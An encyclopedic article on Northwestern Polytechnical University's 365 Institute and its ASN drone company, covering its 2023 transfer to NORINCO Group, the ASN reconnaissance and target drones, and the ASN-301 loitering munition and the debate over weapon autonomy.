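# Northwestern Polytechnical University's 365 Institute and the ASN drones

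## The institute, the company and who owns them

The 365 Institute is a Chinese drone research institute founded in 1984 by Northwestern Polytechnical University (NPU) in Xi'an. A company, Xi'an Aisheng Technology Group, was set up in 1992 to build and sell the aircraft. It makes the ASN drones: reconnaissance aircraft, attack drones and targets for gun and missile crews to practise on. Its main customer is China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The university controlled the company until December 2023, when a state arms maker, China North Industries Group Corporation (NORINCO Group), took control.

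The institute and the company go by several names because they operated as one organisation under two names for some thirty years. The institute's proper title is the UAV Research Institute of NPU (UAV stands for unmanned aerial vehicle), and it is also called the No. 365 Research Institute. "Aisheng" is the company's Chinese name. "ASN" is both the company's English name and the prefix on its aircraft, so Xi'an ASN Technology Group is the same firm and the ASN-206 is one of its drones. Many writers also shorten the university's name to NWPU. In *China's Military Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Industry*, a background paper for a commission of the US Congress, Hsu, Murray and colleagues (2013) treated the company and institute as a single body with two names, which was a fair description at the time.

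An arms business inside a university looks less odd in China than it does from abroad. NPU is one of seven universities under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology nicknamed the "Seven Sons of National Defence" for their close ties to the defence industry. Two of the others, Beihang University in Beijing and Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, have also built military drones. Hsu and colleagues called university programmes the backbone of Chinese drone development, and their list of the PLA's main drones supports this. Of its fourteen entries, one of which is an Israeli import, nine came from these three universities or their companies: six from NPU and Aisheng, two from Beihang and one from Nanjing.

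### Three founding dates

Accounts of the organisation start it in 1958, 1984 or 1992, and each year belongs to something real.

NPU traces its first small drone to 1958, the year after two colleges merged to form the university. The institute dates from 1984, when the responsible ministry made NPU the chief designer of small drones, which meant it answered for the whole aircraft. The company was founded on 14 July 1992.

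The dates of the aircraft provide a rough check on this. Hsu and colleagues put the Ba-2, a target drone, in service in the early 1970s and credit it to NPU, which they call the "precursor" of the company. That makes sense only if the university was building drones well before it had an institute for them. They date the ASN-104 and ASN-105 reconnaissance drones to the late 1980s and list them under the company's name, although the company did not yet exist, so the institute must have developed them and the company's name must have been applied later. The same paper gives the company 50 years of drone development as of 2013. That implies a start in the early 1960s, which is close to 1958, given that 50 is a round number, and far from the other two dates.

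A firm has some reason to prefer the earliest year. Hsu and colleagues thought the published information on university drone programmes was mostly reliable, but warned that it might at times be overstated to encourage sales or investment. The relevant year is 1958 for how long people at NPU have worked on drones and 1992 for ownership, because NORINCO Group took over the company, not the university's longer history of drone work.

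### The change of control

Aisheng became a limited company in 2021. This mattered for the takeover because the older type of Chinese state enterprise has no shares, whereas the owner of a limited company can transfer all or part of its capital. The agreement that brought in NORINCO Group followed in February 2023, and control passed on 18 December 2023. NORINCO Group posted its notice on 20 December and NPU posted one on 26 December, so later accounts that give either date have probably used the date of a notice.

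The handover shows who controls Aisheng, but not whether NPU kept a minority holding and still draws some of the profit. A group can control a company with all of its shares, a bare majority, or sometimes less if the other shareholders agree to follow its lead.

The China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre, wrote in a May 2025 profile of the 365 Institute that NORINCO would take a stake in the university. It almost certainly meant a stake in the university's company, because a Chinese public university has no shares to sell and NPU still belongs to the industry ministry. The deal was much narrower than a stake in NPU, which would have made NORINCO Group, an arms maker, part-owner of every laboratory on the campus.

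The buyer is very large. NORINCO Group's *中国兵器工业集团宣传简介*, a promotional brochure, gives it more than 50 subsidiary groups and directly managed units, 223,000 staff and assets of 578 billion yuan (roughly 80 billion US dollars) at the end of 2024. The group makes tanks and other armoured vehicles, long-range artillery and air defence weapons for the army, and it supplies guided munitions and optical equipment across the services. It describes itself as the only one of China's big defence groups that equips the army, navy, air force, rocket force and information support force as well as the police. (An export company with a nearly identical name, China North Industries Corporation, also goes by Norinco, which causes some confusion of its own.)

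*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists NORINCO as one of the three state-owned enterprises that won the most AI-related contracts from the PLA. Aisheng thus moved from a university with one well-known drone business to a group that already sold to nearly every part of the armed forces.

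The transfer moved Aisheng from one branch of the state to another rather than privatising it. NPU answers to the industry ministry, and NORINCO Group answers to the commission that supervises the central government's companies. The transfer also fits a wider policy, as the Chinese government had been pressing universities since 2018 to part with businesses that had little to do with teaching and research.

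NORINCO Group bought Beihang's drone company in the same year, so by the end of 2023 the arms maker controlled the drone companies of both universities. NPU, Aisheng and Beihang account for eight of the fourteen entries on the 2013 list.

### NPU's other drone bodies

NPU continued its drone work after it gave up Aisheng, and outside descriptions are most prone to error on this point. Three other bodies with similar names have formed around that work.

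The State Key Laboratory of UAV Technology holds a title that the Chinese government gives to research groups it wants to support over the long term. Such laboratories produce findings and trained people, not fleets of aircraft. The National Engineering Research Center for UAV Systems is closer to manufacturing, because the government sets up such centres to turn research into things that industry can make. It is the easiest of the three to mistake for the company. Neither title establishes a shareholding in Aisheng, and a paper from the laboratory or the centre is not by itself evidence of what Aisheng builds.

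The Unmanned System Research Institute dates from 2017, decades after the 365 Institute, and its name suggests a wider remit, since unmanned systems include boats and ground vehicles as well as aircraft. It stayed with the university. A tender notice from December 2025, two years after the takeover, lists the buyer as the university's Institute of Unmanned System Technology, another English rendering of the name (Northwestern Polytechnical University, 2025). The institute wanted a workshop gate and some third-floor rooms renovated and was paying with donations. The notice is limited evidence, but it shows the institute acting and spending money as a unit of NPU.

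Chinese defence institutes often have numbers, and these cause mistakes just as their names do. In November 2017 NPU signed an agreement with the 716th Research Institute of the China Shipbuilding Industry Corporation to cooperate on joint training, basic research, engineering problems and the use of results (Fan 2018, *Northwestern Polytechnical University and CSSC 716 Research Institute Sign Strategic Cooperation Agreement*). The China Aerospace Studies Institute's report mistakenly calls the shipbuilders' institute the "365th". Anyone who relies on that passage will wrongly conclude that NPU signed an agreement with its own drone institute, or that a shipbuilder owns the 365 Institute.

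Before 2023, such mix-ups did limited harm because the university backed all of these bodies. Now they attribute university research to an arms maker, or an arms maker's work to the university, which matters to anyone deciding which organisation a foreign laboratory may work with or sell to.

Beihang University separated research from business in a similar way. According to its *Institute of Unmanned Systems*, the university set up a drone design institute on 4 December 1978, on instructions from the ministry then responsible for aviation, and restructured it on 15 June 2016 to deepen its research. NPU opened its newer institute the following year. Both universities therefore had their own research body well before they gave up their companies, so each could hand over a manufacturer and carry on with the research. It is hard to tell from the dates alone whether anyone planned it that way.

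### Whether an ASN drone is still a university product

Aisheng, the company that makes the ASN drones, has belonged to NORINCO Group rather than NPU since 18 December 2023. Describing it as NPU's commercial arm was accurate in 2022 but is now out of date.

Much of the range predates the sale. Hsu and colleagues report that the ASN-206 was in service by the mid-1990s, the ASN-207 by the early 2000s and the ASN-209 by about 2011. The ASN-301 attack drone was shown publicly years before the sale. Engineers designed these aircraft while the university owned the firm, so all of them can accurately be described as "developed under NPU, now made by a NORINCO Group company".

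A drone that Aisheng's engineers begin after the sale is a harder case. It depends on how many of the design ideas still come from the university, and a change of owner need not reduce that. Aisheng's designs rest on decades of the university's work, and a drone maker in Xi'an would probably keep hiring from the city's aeronautical university. NORINCO Group also has its own researchers, and its brochure lists national laboratories and a graduate school that trains students at 14 institutes, some of them in Xi'an. It could in principle replace what NPU supplies, but it has little reason to do so soon.

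NORINCO Group's dealings with Beihang suggest that it wants the research as well as the factory. The two signed a strategic agreement on 16 September 2022, before the purchase of the drone company. Wang reported for the university that a NORINCO Group delegation visited Beihang's unmanned systems institute before the ceremony, and that the hopes voiced for the agreement included joint work on technical bottlenecks, more basic research and putting results into use. Such an agreement makes Beihang a research partner that may influence the product considerably but does not decide what the company builds or who may buy it.

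Beihang's former company also gives an early indication of how credit shifts after such a sale. In a November 2026 test, a 7-tonne-class cargo drone able to carry 3.5 tonnes dropped a load from a height of 300 metres. Global Times' *China's 7-ton-class logistics drone completes airdrop test, advancing intelligent delivery capabilities* (2026) calls it the NORINCO LUCA, names NORINCO UAS as its developer and dates its first flight to March 2026. Writing for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Gu (2026), in *大型运投无人机“长鹰-8”完成运输投送试验*, calls what is plainly the same aircraft the Changying-8. Changying was the brand of Beihang's company. The shared name strongly suggests, but does not prove, that the same engineers built the drone. If they did, some of the design work may well date from when Beihang owned the company. Gu credits NORINCO Group and does not mention the university.

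## Target drones and reconnaissance aircraft

The institute's reconnaissance drones grew out of its target drones, which are aircraft built to be shot at. *An overview of the development of target drones and associated autonomous control* (Wang Daobo, Ren and colleagues, 2017) defines a target drone by its purpose, which is to imitate how an enemy aircraft or missile appears in the air so that engineers can test anti-aircraft weapons and crews can train on them. It has to fly at a believable speed and height, and it has to be cheap because a good crew will destroy it. A reconnaissance drone is meant to be recovered, and it has to reach a place its operators cannot see, track its own position, hold a camera steady and get the pictures back to them.

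Target drones and reconnaissance aircraft share much of their hardware. A propeller-driven target already has a light airframe, a small piston engine, a radio receiver for commands and often a parachute for recovery if the gunners miss. To make a reconnaissance aircraft, a designer adds a camera, better navigation and a radio that can send as well as receive.

### The Ba targets and the claim to be first

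"Ba" is Chinese for "target". Hsu and colleagues list the Ba-2 as a multipurpose target and the Ba-9 as one for naval anti-aircraft gunners, and put a question mark for the Ba-9's date. StrategyPage's *Warplanes* (2009) names two more propeller-driven targets that the navy's gunners used, the ASN-5 and ASN-7. The Ba and ASN numbers look like a single series, which would make the Ba-9 and the ASN-9 the same aircraft, but this is a guess based on the numbering.

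According to a 2017 profile of two of its designers, NPU built China's first drone in 1958. The Chinese news site Huanqiu republished the profile from the university's own news service. Other versions of the claim say only that it was China's first target drone. The rival for that title is the Chang Kong-1, a jet-powered target from what is now Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics.

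According to Hsu and colleagues, the Soviet Union supplied China with La-17 target drones until it cut off technical aid in 1960, and China then reverse-engineered the La-17 to make the Chang Kong-1. The air force started the work, and Nanjing took it over sometime from 1965 to 1968, depending on the account. The Chang Kong-1 first flew in 1969 and entered service in the late 1970s.

By these dates, NPU was first. Its 1958 aircraft predates the whole project for Nanjing's Chang Kong-1 jet, and its Ba-2 entered service in the early 1970s, several years before the Chang Kong-1 did. But the only evidence offered for the 1958 date is the university's own statement, made almost sixty years later, and building one early aircraft is far short of supplying targets to gunners. The two service dates are better evidence because they come from outside the university, but they support only the narrower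 claim that the Ba-2 was in use before the Chang Kong-1.

The two aircraft served different purposes. The Chang Kong-1 weighed about two tonnes and imitated a jet, which missile crews need for training. StrategyPage reports that it usually survived only one flight, despite having a parachute, and that China could not afford to build many. A small propeller target is too slow to imitate a jet, but gun crews can learn a good deal from shooting at it, and a navy can afford to lose it.

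### From the D-4 to the ASN-105

NPU's D-4, a small propeller aircraft, links the target drones and the reconnaissance aircraft. *D-4 UAV (Xian NPU)* (Pike, 1998) lists its roles as reconnaissance, surveillance and target. Tsai (2013), a Taiwanese air force colonel, gives the fullest account of its history in *中共無人飛行載具現況及性能簡介*, a survey of China's drones. NPU began work in March 1980, flew the aircraft in October 1982 and started small-batch production in 1985. Its early work was mostly civilian. It photographed mines, towns, reservoirs and archaeological sites, covering about 30 square kilometres per flight. It already took off with a rocket and came down by parachute, both automatically.

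The army version became the ASN-104. Tsai gives it a length of 3.32 metres, the same as Pike gives for the D-4, which is good evidence that the airframe carried over. The wingspans differ, at 3.4 and 4.30 metres, but one of them may be a misprint. The ASN-104 carried 30 kg of equipment for two hours, within 60 km of its controllers. The ASN-105B was larger, with a five-metre wing, and carried 40 kg for seven hours, within 150 km of its controllers.

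Tsai writes that the company adapted the D-4 for the army after 1992, but Hsu and colleagues write that it entered service in the late 1980s. Tsai may have dated the aircraft by the firm that later sold it.

*Unmanned tactical aircraft* (Tiron, 2004) describes a full ASN-105B system as six aircraft, a main and a mobile control station, a launcher, a shelter for interpreting television and infrared images, and another for processing photographs. The aircraft could observe in real time, but photographic reconnaissance could be slow at this stage because the film had to be developed after landing.

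### The ASN-206, 207 and 209

The ASN-206 introduced a new layout, with the propeller at the back of a short body, between two thin booms that carry the tail. This leaves the nose clear for cameras. The aircraft also sends reconnaissance data to the ground during flight. Tsai reports that it can immediately give gunners a target's coordinates and then help them correct their fire. This is probably the biggest practical advance in the whole line, because a gun battery can make far better use of images taken a minute ago than images taken hours earlier.

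When the ASN-206 appeared, *Flight International* published the maker's figures, including a 50-horsepower HS-700 engine. Minnick (2011), in *China's Silver Hawk UAV Program Advances*, found the same engine listed in a company brochure from the 2010 Zhuhai air show and reports that it also powers the ASN-207 and 208. He thought it most likely powered a naval version of the ASN-209 as well. If so, the 209 has about 30 per cent less power per kilogram than the 206, and its longer endurance must come from more fuel and a bigger wing.

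The most useful figures for the ASN-209 come from StrategyPage's *Warplanes* (2012), which lists maximum endurance separately from the length of a usual mission. The aviation news site FlightGlobal reports a model of the aircraft at Zhuhai as early as 2010. In the table, "unattributed" marks a figure repeated second-hand.

| | ASN-206 | ASN-207 | ASN-209 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-off weight | 222 kg (maker, in Flight International) | – | 320 kg (StrategyPage) |
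| Payload | 50 kg (unattributed) | 100 kg (unattributed) | 50 kg (StrategyPage) |
| Endurance | up to 8 hours (maker, in Flight International) | up to 16 hours (unattributed) | 10 hours at most, usually about 8 (StrategyPage) |
| Range | 150 km (maker, in Flight International); 200 km (Tsai) | 600 km (unattributed); 150–200 km class (Hsu and colleagues) | 200 km (StrategyPage, Minnick) |
| Date | finished December 1994 (Tsai); in service mid-1990s (Hsu and colleagues) | in service early 2000s (Hsu and colleagues) | model shown 2010 (FlightGlobal); in service about 2011 (Hsu and colleagues) |

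The figures in the ASN-207 column are the most doubtful. They show twice the payload of its successor and over 50% more endurance. Some of the difference may be real, since Hsu and colleagues also single out the 207 for endurance. But payload and fuel share the same weight limit, so an aircraft that can carry 100 kg or fly for 16 hours probably cannot do both on one flight.

Hsu and colleagues give inconsistent dates for the ASN-206. They list it as in service by the mid-1990s but later write that the company created it in the late 1990s. The later date is probably a mistake, since Tsai's date of December 1994 fits the list.

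According to a persistent but unconfirmed report, the Israeli firm Tadiran Spectralink helped with the ASN-206. The report is plausible because Tadiran specialised in airborne radio links, the part that set the 206 apart from its predecessors, and Israel sold China the Harpy anti-radiation drone in the 1990s. Tsai credits Israel with the Harpy but mentions no foreign help with the 206. Hsu and colleagues describe China's drone industry since the 1980s as largely home-grown, with the Harpy as the one exception, but their study left out makers of electronics and components and could easily have missed a bought-in radio. The 206 has the same twin booms and rear propeller as Israeli drones of the 1980s, but this is weak evidence of Israeli help because drones from several other Chinese makers also had them by 2011.

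Sources differ on whether the "Silver Eagle" (also translated "Silver Hawk", because the Chinese word covers both birds) is the ASN-209 itself or a modified version. Hsu and colleagues use the name for the ASN-209 in naval service, and the South China Morning Post also treats the two as one aircraft. FlightGlobal compared photographs and found the two nearly identical except for four upright fittings on the Silver Eagle, two on the body and one on each wing. Minnick identifies the fittings as antennas and describes the aircraft as a modified ASN-209 that relays communications for the navy.

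Minnick's reading of the Silver Eagle as a naval derivative of the ASN-209 fits best. He cites an unconfirmed Chinese report of a first test flight on 1 June 2011, and the navy was using the aircraft that same year. That would be very quick for a new drone but reasonable for an existing one with new radios. The army also flies the 209 family, so the name "ASN-209" alone does not identify an aircraft as naval.

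### A flight from launch to recovery

According to StrategyPage, an ASN-209 unit has one control van and six to ten trucks, each carrying a drone and its launcher. The drone takes off from a rail on the back of the truck. A rocket booster pushes it to flying speed within seconds, whereas with its piston engine alone it would need a runway. On the ASN-104 and 105B, the empty booster then drops away, according to Tsai.

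In flight, the drone's operators can command it directly or let it follow a stored route. According to Tsai, operators of military drones in general usually launch them by remote control and switch to the stored program before the aircraft reaches its working area. The program keeps the drone on course if the radio drops out, and direct control lets the crew turn back for another look at something unexpected.

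Operators no longer need a stick to control a drone directly. FlightGlobal, citing a PLA-sponsored website, reported that the operator of a Silver Eagle used a mouse and keyboard during a flight of about three hours in a naval exercise. A person can use these to pick a point on a map or enter a height, but could hardly keep a small aircraft level in gusty air with them, so the autopilot must have been handling the moment-to-moment flying.

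Over the target area, the drone sends camera images to the van over the data link. The system calculates the coordinates of a point in an image from the drone's position and height and the camera's angle. If the drone is at 2,400 metres and the camera is looking down at 45 degrees, a one-degree error in the camera's tilt moves the calculated point by about 84 metres. At 1,000 metres, the same error moves it by about 35 metres.

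At the end of its flight, the drone returns to a recovery area and descends by parachute. Binnie (2025) notes in *Namibia parades Chinese UAV* that the ASN-209 has skids to help absorb the impact.

Because the aircraft need no runway, a unit can operate them from a field or roadside close to the guns it supports, and an enemy cannot ground them by bombing an airfield. However, StrategyPage says that aircraft that land by parachute get "banged up a lot" and judges that a battalion with ten of them could keep up a round-the-clock watch for a week at best. Every flight also uses up a booster, and somebody has to drive out and fetch the aircraft.

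### Keeping watch with two aircraft

The ASN-209's published figures are a maximum endurance of 10 hours, a cruising speed of 140 km/h and a radius of 200 km. At that speed, flying to full radius and back takes about 2.9 hours, which leaves about 7.1 hours on station.

If two aircraft take turns, the first has to fly home, be prepared and fly out again during the second's 7.1 hours on station. The two journeys take 2.9 hours, so the ground crew has about 4.3 hours to find the drone, bring it back, repair it, repack the parachute, refuel, fit a new booster and launch. That looks feasible for an undamaged aircraft, but one bad landing would interrupt coverage.

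On the usual mission of about eight hours, time on station falls to 5.1 hours and the time available for turning an aircraft round falls to 2.3, roughly half what it was. A third aircraft would raise the turnaround time to 7.4 hours. Two aircraft can in theory cover a point at full radius continuously, but a commander who depended on the pictures would want at least three.

The same calculation gives some idea of the basis for StrategyPage's one-week limit. With eight-hour missions at full radius, a continuous watch takes 4.7 flights a day, or about 33 a week, which is little more than three landings each for ten aircraft. Either StrategyPage was pessimistic or parachute landings are very hard on these drones. A watch closer to base needs fewer flights, because the aircraft spend less of each one travelling.

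### Radio line of sight

Distance also limits the data link, which needs a clear path between the drone and the van, because the Earth's surface curves away. Over a distance d, the ground drops by about d²/2R, where R is the Earth's radius. The atmosphere bends radio waves slightly downwards, so they reach a little past the visible horizon, and engineers allow for this by using four-thirds of the true radius, or about 8,500 km. At 200 km the drop is 40,000/17,000, or about 2.35 km, so a drone that far away has to fly at roughly 2,400 metres for a ground antenna to reach it, and higher if there are hills in between.

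Two published heights agree reasonably well with this. StrategyPage's *Warplanes* (2004) states that the ASN-105B must fly at 6,600 feet (about 2,000 metres) or higher to work at 150 km. The formula gives a minimum of 1,300 metres, so StrategyPage's figure includes a sensible margin. With the same margin, an aircraft at 200 km would need about 3,600 metres. UAS Vision's report on the Silver Eagle exercise gives a cruising speed of 134 km/h, very close to the ASN-209's published 140, and a height above 9,000 feet (2,700 metres). At that height, the radio horizon is about 216 km away.

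By the same formula, the 600 km claimed for the ASN-207 cannot be a radius for direct control. The drone would have to fly at about 21,000 metres to stay in direct contact at that distance, and the maker gives the closely related ASN-206 a ceiling of 5,000 to 6,000 metres. The 600 km may describe flight on a stored program or through relays.

Relays are the usual way to extend a drone's radio link beyond the horizon, and Minnick reports that the ASN-209 can use both ground and airborne relays. A relay aircraft flying 100 km from the van at 2,400 metres would be within easy range of the van and have a horizon about 200 km away in every direction. Over flat country, a second drone could then work 300 km from the van, or stay at 200 km and descend to 1,000 metres, below much of the cloud, where its pictures would be sharper and its coordinates more accurate.

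Continuous surveillance with a relay drone takes at least four aircraft instead of two, because the relay needs relieving just as the camera drone does. At a range of 300 km, an ASN-209 would also spend 4.3 of its 10 flight hours travelling there and back. A satellite link, which Aisheng planned for its ASN-229A attack drone, removes the need for a relay but requires a larger aircraft.

Relays are particularly useful to the navy because ships' antennas are close to the water. Two ships with antennas 25 metres up lose direct radio contact at about 41 km. With a Silver Eagle between them at 2,700 metres, they could in principle stay in contact more than 400 km apart, which is probably why the navy wanted this airframe to carry radios before cameras.

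### The hand-launched models

The ASN-15 is at the small end of the range, and a soldier can launch it by throwing it into the air. Aisheng showed it at Zhuhai in November 2000. It weighs 6.5 kg, flies for an hour at up to 90 km/h, and lands on its belly or by parachute. StrategyPage likened it to a hobbyist's radio-controlled aircraft and thought that its builders had used parts from shops in places like Hong Kong. Tsai wrote in 2013 that the Chinese army's reconnaissance battalions used it more than any other drone.

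Operators can control the ASN-15 out to 10 km. A small, low-powered radio probably sets this limit, since from the aircraft's maximum height of 500 metres the horizon is about 90 km away, and its hour of flying time would allow a trip of 40 km each way. A range of 10 km is enough for a unit that wants to see over the next hill. The ASN-217 is a later hand-launched model. Aisheng also displayed the ASN-213, a 5 kg prototype that Hsu and colleagues describe as able to fold its wings in flight.

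Small drones can now also operate without a runway by taking off and landing vertically. In the Namibian parade that Binnie reported in June 2025, a truck behind the probable ASN-209 carried two smaller winged drones, of unidentified make, with what looked like electric rotors for this purpose. Such a drone doesn't need a booster or a parachute, but it has to carry its rotors for the whole flight.

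## Attack drones and the question of autonomy

An ASN-209 can fly a stored route for hours with nobody steering it, and manufacturers often call this autonomous flight. The word "autonomous" also covers two more serious abilities: finding a target without help, and attacking it without a further human decision. A weapon can have either one alone. A cruise missile strikes without anyone confirming the attack, but a person chose its target before launch. Software can pick out a vehicle in a camera image and still leave a person to decide whether to fire. Most of the worry is about weapons that do both, because then no person chooses the specific target.

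The reconnaissance drones are at the low end of this scale, because soldiers find the targets in the pictures and a gun battery does the shooting. An armed drone under remote control is deadlier but not much more autonomous, since its crew still looks at the picture and gives the order to fire. The ASN-301, an anti-radiation drone, is at the high end. Its crew launches it towards an area where they expect enemy radars, and it searches for a radar signal and flies into the source.

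NPU engineers have also worked on an attack drone that keeps a person involved while it searches for a target. Yang and Zhu (2015), in *A Searching Law for Seeker for Television Image Guided Attack UAV*, calculated how a drone's television camera should sweep the ground so that a gunner at the ground station could judge the picture more easily. To check that the method was feasible, they applied it to an existing television-guided attack drone. The second author, Zhu Xiaoping, also led the design of the ASN-301, so he has worked on attack drones with both low and high autonomy.

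### The ASN-229A

The ASN-229A is Aisheng's remotely controlled armed drone. Hsu and colleagues described it in 2013 as a long-endurance prototype that could carry air-to-ground missiles, and said the timeline for fielding it was unknown. Its satellite link would have let a crew see the target and approve each shot from far beyond the radio horizon.

There is no good public evidence that Aisheng's design ever entered service. The Chinese air force did adopt a broadly similar armed drone, the GJ-1, but this is a version of the Wing Loong, made by a rival company in Chengdu that had displayed its aircraft alongside weapons at the 2012 Zhuhai air show. Aisheng's design was probably never adopted, though outsiders could easily have missed a small trial batch.

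### What the ASN-301 is for

The ASN-301 is a loitering munition, a drone that waits over an area and destroys a target by crashing into it. Zhu Xiaoping and his wife, Zhou Zhou, designed it with their team at NPU. According to the profile that Huanqiu republished, Zhu was chief engineer of the university's drone institute, and Zhou also led the design of a solar-powered Wi-Fi drone. Some of their projects were so secret that they had to work under assumed names.

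*Development and prospect of anti-radiation unmanned aerial vehicles* (Zhu, Zhu et al., 2024) defines the type as a weapon that suppresses radar and communications over a long period and destroys them. Suppression matters as much as destruction, because the drone can be useful without hitting anything. While it is overhead, a radar crew can either switch off, which blinds the air defences, or stay on and give the drone a signal to home in on.

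An anti-radiation missile does a similar job much faster, but it is in the air for minutes at most, so a crew that switches its radar off in time may outlast it. A drone can wait for the radar to come back on. Zhang and Dong (2025), in *UAV swarms and their takeoff method for high-end warfare*, list an endurance of more than four hours for the JWS-01, an export name for the ASN-301. But the drone is slower than a missile, which makes it easier to shoot down. Unlike a reconnaissance drone, it needs no fuel for a return flight, and it can make only one successful attack.

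Published accounts put an ASN-301 fire unit at up to 54 drones. A battery of the Harpy, the Israeli weapon that the ASN-301 resembles, is also usually said to have 54, with 18 on each of three trucks. But Mandal's *China conducts vehicle-launched loitering munition live-fire exercise* describes state television footage of a Chinese launcher with six mounts, and at six drones per truck a unit of 54 would need nine trucks. The Chinese army may well organise its units that way, but the figure may also come from a description of the Harpy.

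The ASN-301 was first seen in public as a mock-up at an arms fair in Abu Dhabi in early 2017, but UAS Vision's *China's Replica of Original Shahed-136 Drone Bought from Israel* dates its debut to the military parade of 30 July that year. According to Huanqiu, forty drones of three types took part in the parade: the ASN-301, a radar jammer and a communications jammer. Zhao (2017), in *Xi inspects troops as China's military might on show*, called the display the first time the PLA had publicly shown its capacity for information operations.

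The footage Mandal describes came from a live firing by the Eastern Theater Command, the part of the PLA that faces Taiwan. Mandal took it to mean that the weapon could soon enter service. By 2025, the trade site Army Recognition was treating live-fire footage as confirmation that front-line units had the weapon. A televised firing is decent evidence that soldiers are using it but doesn't show how many they have.

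Sources also name different makers. The photograph with Mandal's article is captioned "AVIC's ASN-301", though AVIC, a state aircraft group, has never owned Aisheng. Army Recognition links the JWS-01 name to Norinco. The most likely reason is that reporters at arms fairs credit whoever is running the stand. Army Recognition also gives Feilong 300A as another name for the ASN-301, but this is doubtful because Zhang and Dong list an FL300B, presumably from the Feilong family, as a separate, heavier aircraft.

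### Whether it copies the Harpy

Israel sold Harpy drones to China in the 1990s. UAS Vision reports that the sale was for 100 drones at 55 million dollars, or 550,000 dollars each, but it is a weak source for the terms of a contract. Hsu and colleagues write that the Harpy entered Chinese service in the early 2000s.

The ASN-301 obviously resembles the Harpy. Rojkes Dombe (2017), in *China Unveils a Harpy-Type Loitering Munition*, relays a report from the defence publisher Janes that called it a near-copy, with a triangular wing, a rear propeller, the same weight and a slightly shorter body. Zhang and Dong's figures for the JWS-01 match that description, which helps confirm that the two names refer to one aircraft. But the other anti-radiation drones in their table weaken the argument from appearance.

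| Drone | Origin | Take-off weight | Length | Wingspan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JWS-01 (ASN-301) | China | 135 kg | 2.50 m | 2.20 m |
| Harpy | Israel | 135 kg | 2.70 m | 2.10 m |
| DAR | Germany | 120 kg | 2.30 m | 2.00 m |
| Lark | South Africa | 120 kg | 2.43 m | 2.10 m |
| Chien Hsiang | Taiwan | 150 kg | 2.20 m | 2.00 m |

All five have a piston engine driving a propeller at the back, and the German design goes back to the 1980s. Engineers who want a small, cheap aircraft that can carry a warhead to a radar seem to arrive at much the same size. The ASN-301 is closer in length to the South African Lark than to the Harpy. Its weight is identical to the Harpy's, though, and China had Harpys while NPU was developing its own drone. These two facts suggest a link more strongly than the similar size does.

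The dates are reasonably consistent with the Chinese weapon being a copy of the Harpy. Huanqiu's October 2017 profile credits the couple with nearly 20 years of work, so they began in about 1998, after China had turned to Israel for the Harpy. Zhou Zhou led an anti-radiation drone project at NPU that finished in 2004. That year the United States objected to Israel's servicing of China's Harpys, which would have made a home-built replacement more attractive. Hsu and colleagues still listed the Harpy as the PLA's only anti-radiation drone in 2013, so the Chinese weapon either reached the troops much later or did so unnoticed.

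Huanqiu's profile presents the ASN-301 as China's own achievement, reached after a very hard start and countless failed test flights. A university news service would be unlikely to mention drawing on an Israeli company's design, but the account may still be true. The difficult part of such a weapon is the seeker, the receiver that picks out a radar's signal and guides the drone towards it. A team with a complete Harpy could still need years to reproduce the electronics. Photographs show only the airframe, which is the easiest part to copy.

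The China Aerospace Studies Institute says only that the ASN-301 is "possibly a clone" of Israel's Harpy, and the evidence does not support a firmer claim. "Clone" implies that the internal components match, but nobody outside China has published a comparison of the two drones' seekers or any document showing a transfer of the design. The Harpy was very probably the model for the ASN-301, though it is not known how much of the finished weapon's design is Israeli.

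Comparisons with Iran's Shahed-136, which also has a triangular wing and a rear propeller, are more misleading. UAS Vision points out that the Shahed mostly strikes fixed targets that someone has identified beforehand. Its autonomy is therefore similar to a cruise missile's.

### Human control after launch

Sellers of the Harpy present its autonomy as an advantage. Palladyne AI's sales page, *HARPY*, describes it as "Fully autonomous" and says that a crew can launch it without knowing where the target is. Critics of such weapons agree on this point, which makes the claim more credible than most marketing.

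A US Defense Department directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The American researchers Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz applied a similar test in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2015) and concluded that the Harpy is an autonomous weapon. The person who launches a Harpy decides to attack any enemy radars that may be in an area, and the weapon's seeker determines which one to hit. Someone launching an ordinary anti-radiation missile usually has a particular radar in mind.

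The opposing view is that people exercise control earlier. Officers decide whether to launch, when, and over what area, and engineers fix the class of target in advance. The weapon does not learn or change its purpose in flight. A transmitting radar in a war zone is also much easier to identify correctly than a man with a rifle, and it is usually a legitimate target. On this view, a Harpy is closer to a homing torpedo, which navies have fired since the 1940s, than to a robot soldier.

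The strength of this argument depends on how long the weapon waits and how narrow its class of targets is. Little time passes between a missile's launch and its impact, so its target is unlikely to change much. An ASN-301 can stay up for four hours, in which a merchant ship doing 20 knots covers about 150 km. A vessel that was nowhere near the area at launch could be in the middle of it, with its navigation radar on, before the drone runs out of fuel. The frequency band that Army Recognition gives for the ASN-301 is wide enough to include ordinary ship, weather and airport radars. A seeker may be able to tell these from military radars by the pattern of the signal, but how reliably the Chinese seeker does so is not public. Zhu and colleagues also include communications equipment among the targets of anti-radiation drones, and civilians own a great deal of it.

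A way to call off the attack would answer much of this, but it would be hard to provide over the ASN-301's full range. Zhang and Dong list a ceiling of 3,000 metres for the Harpy. If the ASN-301 flies no higher than that, it loses direct radio contact with a ground station at about 225 km, less than half its listed range of 500 km. Beyond that distance, a crew would need a relay aircraft or a satellite to watch or stop the drone.

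Israeli industry has since restored a role for a human operator. Lappin reports in *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition* that the Mini Harpy combines radar homing with a camera through which an operator can guide the attack. Designers can therefore include both radar homing and human control, though this adds some weight, expense and dependence on a radio link that an enemy may jam.

Almost all of this argument is about the Harpy or this type of weapon in general. Public information on the ASN-301 covers its purpose and its radar-homing seeker, but not whether an operator can redirect it or call it off. Calling it an autonomous weapon is therefore an inference from how the type works. The inference is strong, because a drone that hunts for radars at that distance with no person confirming the target meets the American definition. The points about launch decisions and fixed target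 classes are offered as reasons why such a weapon can be acceptable, and do not really count against calling it autonomous.

China's official definition is much narrower. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons, the Chinese government said the basic characteristics of these weapons include that nobody can stop them once they have started and that they learn and expand their abilities beyond what people expect. The ASN-301 might meet the first condition but almost certainly fails the second, so China could support a ban on autonomous weapons under this definition and still keep all its ASN-301s.

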